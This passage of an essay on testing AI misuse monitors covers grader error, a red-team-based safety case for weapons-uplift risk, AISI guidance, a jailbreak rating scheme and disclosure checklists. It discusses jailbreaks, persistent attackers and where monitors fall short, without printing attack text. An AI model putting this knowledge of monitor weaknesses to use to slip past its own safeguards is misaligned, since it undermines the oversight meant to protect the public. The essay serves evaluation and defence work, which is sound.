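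Errors in judging the answers can also distort a comparison. If *α* is the true rate of harmful answers, the rate that an automated grader reports will on average be

*T* × *α* + *F* × (1 − *α*)

where *T* is the share of harmful answers that the grader recognises and *F* is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly calls harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both produce harmful answers half the time. The grader is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet it reports 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistake on each.

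When a simulated blocking test compares two monitors, both read the same stored answers with the same labels, so the grader can't treat one monitor's answers differently from the other's. The comparison can still be unfair if one monitor makes the same mistakes as the labeller, which could easily happen if the same language model is used for both labelling and monitoring.

### Building a safety case

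A developer can argue that a system is safe by writing a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A developer can argue that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, or that safeguards control what it could do. OpenAI relied mainly on the first kind of argument when it decided to release o3 and o4-mini, because it had judged both models to be below its High level. The argument for a more capable model has to depend much more on safeguards.

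Clymer and colleagues work through an argument of the second kind for a hypothetical company. The company wants to show that its assistant does not raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a fixed threshold. It supports this with three claims:

- The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular route to a weapon. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.
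- The safeguards keep the risk from this route below the threshold.
- The company will keep the safeguards in place and working.

For the second claim, experts first write a set of requests that a novice would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get the answers from the protected system, in any order and with any wording. The company scores each answer by comparing it with a helpful-only model's answer, and plots how many requests each red-teamer has fulfilled after each hour. For example, a red-teamer who finds a reusable method might have ten answers after 40 hours and 50 after 60.

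The company also has to make sure the red-teamers really try. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying them well for success, giving them no shares in the company, and letting them use anything a novice could use, including jailbreaks for sale on black markets.

The next step turns these hours into an estimate of risk. Let *Q* be the number of requests a novice would make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) the extra time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards. If *p* is the probability of making the weapon after a given time, then

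*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q*)

The safeguards delay a novice's progress but do not otherwise change it. The delay reduces risk because some people give up before they succeed. The company estimates how many people try each year, how long they are willing to continue and how much damage a success would do. It then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

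Suppose 20 people try each year. Each needs 100 answers and would ask for two a day, which would take 50 days without safeguards. Anyone who gets all 100 has a 10% chance of success, and nobody has a chance before that. Without the assistant, there would be 0.1 successes a year.

| | Days needed | People who continue that long | Successes per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No safeguards** | 50 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
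| **Each answer takes an extra day** | 150 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **A reusable method takes 20 days to find** | 70 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The monitor's recall affects this calculation only through *E*(*r*), which also depends on the main model's refusals, account bans and the chance of finding a reusable method. A monitor with a given recall on a stored set could therefore belong in either of the last two rows, although the added risk is five times as high in one as in the other.

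Besides adding time for bans, the safety case has to account for how much harm is possible before the developer reacts. In the example, a novice can use at most three answers a day, so a newly discovered jailbreak provides about three useful answers if the company fixes it within 24 hours and about 90 if the fix takes 30 days. The test therefore updates the safeguards every 24 hours or after three successful requests, whichever comes first. Otherwise, a red-teamer with a working jailbreak could get answers to the whole set of requests in one day.

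Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They assume that time is the only thing that stops people, and that people ask for the same answers in the same order with or without safeguards. They argue that the developer can compensate with cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms about risk. The method works worst when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, since the developer would have no time to respond.

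A claim of safety based on the 98.7% block rate depends on guesses about who attacks, how long they persist and what they could do with an answer. The safety case depends on the same guesses. Critics can fairly object that it replaces one measured number with several guesses, but it lists them, so an expert who disagrees with one can change it and see how the result changes.

### AISI's steps for testing safeguards

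Three of the six people who wrote the example safety case worked at AISI, which had published its own advice a few months earlier. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers:

1. state what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom
2. describe the safeguards they plan to use
3. gather and document evidence that these work
4. plan regular reassessments
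5. decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why

A simulated blocking test belongs in the third step. AISI lists tests on existing datasets as one type of evidence, along with red-teaming and automated attacks, and wants third parties to gather or assess some of the evidence.

A figure like 98.7% would be much easier to interpret if the developer decided in advance what recall it needs. Otherwise, it can present almost any high number as a success. The requirement also has to specify the attackers, because 98.7% might be enough against bored teenagers but far too low against a trained biologist.

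In the second step, AISI distinguishes safeguards that act inside the system, those that control who has access, and those that keep the others effective over time. The monitor acts inside the system, so a developer needs separate evidence for bans, which control access, and for the programme that fixes new jailbreaks.

### A common rating for jailbreaks

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it was working with industry partners to define a common rating system for jailbreaks. In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum is an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, so this is probably the system OpenAI meant. Anthropic, another founder, had already published an early draft of a jailbreak severity framework.

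The Forum's framework gives a jailbreak between zero and three points on each of four questions:

- How much does it let an attacker do beyond what other available tools allow?
- How many different kinds of attack does it work for?
- How easily can someone use it?
- How easily can someone find it?

The answers are combined into a rating from low to critical, with the most weight given to the gain over other tools. The Forum is taking comments on this draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it in the meantime.

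Such ratings could help assess the harm from misses. A developer could report that its monitor missed three jailbreaks with a low rating and one with a critical rating, which would be more useful than reporting only that it missed four. But the framework covers only cyberattacks, so it would not apply to OpenAI's biorisk test. It also rates jailbreaks one at a time and doesn't estimate how many a monitor would miss.

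Because the scoring compares a jailbreak with other tools, the same jailbreak will earn fewer points as freely available models improve, even if it helps an attacker just as much. A company could therefore report fewer serious jailbreaks from one year to the next without having improved its safeguards.

### Better tests

The most useful change would be to let red-teamers continue after a block. The developer would record every attempt, every block and the time between them, then report the share of red-teamers who had succeeded after one attempt, ten attempts, 100 attempts and so on. It could also report this share by hours of work, which is the form a safety case needs.

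Many public results still cover only one attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an independent collection of safety tests, reports the chance that an attack breaks a model's safeguards "within one attempt". For chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model from November 2026. This is close to the o3 monitor's miss rate of 1.3%, but the two figures measure different things, and neither covers a second attempt. Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in the tracker's tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. For attacks hidden in material that an AI agent reads, the tracker reports success within 15 attacks, which is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

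Longer tests provide fewer independent results than they seem to. As *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out, an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has completed only one trial. If 20 experts each worked for a month and all failed, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in seven such experts would succeed. This bound sounds less impressive than 98.7%, but it is closer to what the public wants to know.

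The same paper recommends testing the attackers too, by measuring how often they succeed against a model that is known to have the dangerous ability. A developer could give its red-teamers a deliberately weakened monitor without telling them. If they can't get past that one either, their failure against the real monitor is weak evidence that it works. A stored set needs a similar check. If a simple keyword filter catches 300 of the 309 conversations, a sophisticated monitor that catches 305 is only a slight improvement.

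An outside organisation could hold back all the conversations of some red-teamers and run the monitor on those conversations itself, so that nobody at the company could adjust the monitor to fit them.

The set also needs fresh attacks, because a developer that fixes each miss will eventually reach 100% on any set that stays the same. But replacing the old conversations would prevent the developer from spotting regressions. The developer can keep two sets, an old one from which it never removes conversations and a new one that it replaces every few months, and report results on each separately. When it uses a miss from the new set to improve the monitor, that conversation should move to the old set.

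Finally, the developer should publish the false positive rate beside recall, at the same threshold. *FORTRESS* (2025) offers a useful design, pairing each of 500 expert-written adversarial prompts with a harmless version. Such pairs would show whether a monitor reacts to style instead of danger. But they are much harder to classify than ordinary questions, so the developer also needs a sample of real traffic to estimate how many users the monitor will wrongly block.

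### What a report should disclose

Developers often leave out basic numbers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models, in which only one result included the exact numbers of both failures and trials. Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a count that would be closer to what users experience.

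OpenAI did publish both counts for the o3 and o4-mini monitor, along with the approximate hours of red-teaming and the caveat about adaptive attackers. Some other details, such as the exact threshold or the text of a missed attack, could help people evade the monitor. AISI suggests that developers share their full reasoning with relevant third parties and publish a version with sensitive parts removed. Between the two versions, a report of a simulated blocking test should disclose:

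- how many red-teamers took part, what expertise they had, how long they worked, and what the developer asked and paid them to do
- which safeguards were on while they worked, and whether they could see blocks
- how many conversations and distinct attacks the set contains, and what the developer removed from it
- who labelled the conversations, how often the labellers agreed, and whether anyone changed a label after seeing the monitor's verdict
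- whether these conversations, or others by the same red-teamers, influenced the monitor's training or threshold
- which version of the monitor the developer tested, at which threshold, and what text the monitor could read at each point
- what counted as a catch, and whether the block had to come before the harmful text
- how the simulation differed from the product, including what the product does when a check fails
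- the exact numbers of catches and misses, with an interval that allows for related conversations
- the false positive rate at the same threshold, both on ordinary traffic and on harmless questions in the same field
- how serious each miss was, and whether an attacker could reuse the method
- how a simple filter and the previous monitor did on the same set
- how success rose with more attempts and more hours, or a plain statement that the test did not measure this
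- what claim the developer bases on the result, and what score would have counted as a failure
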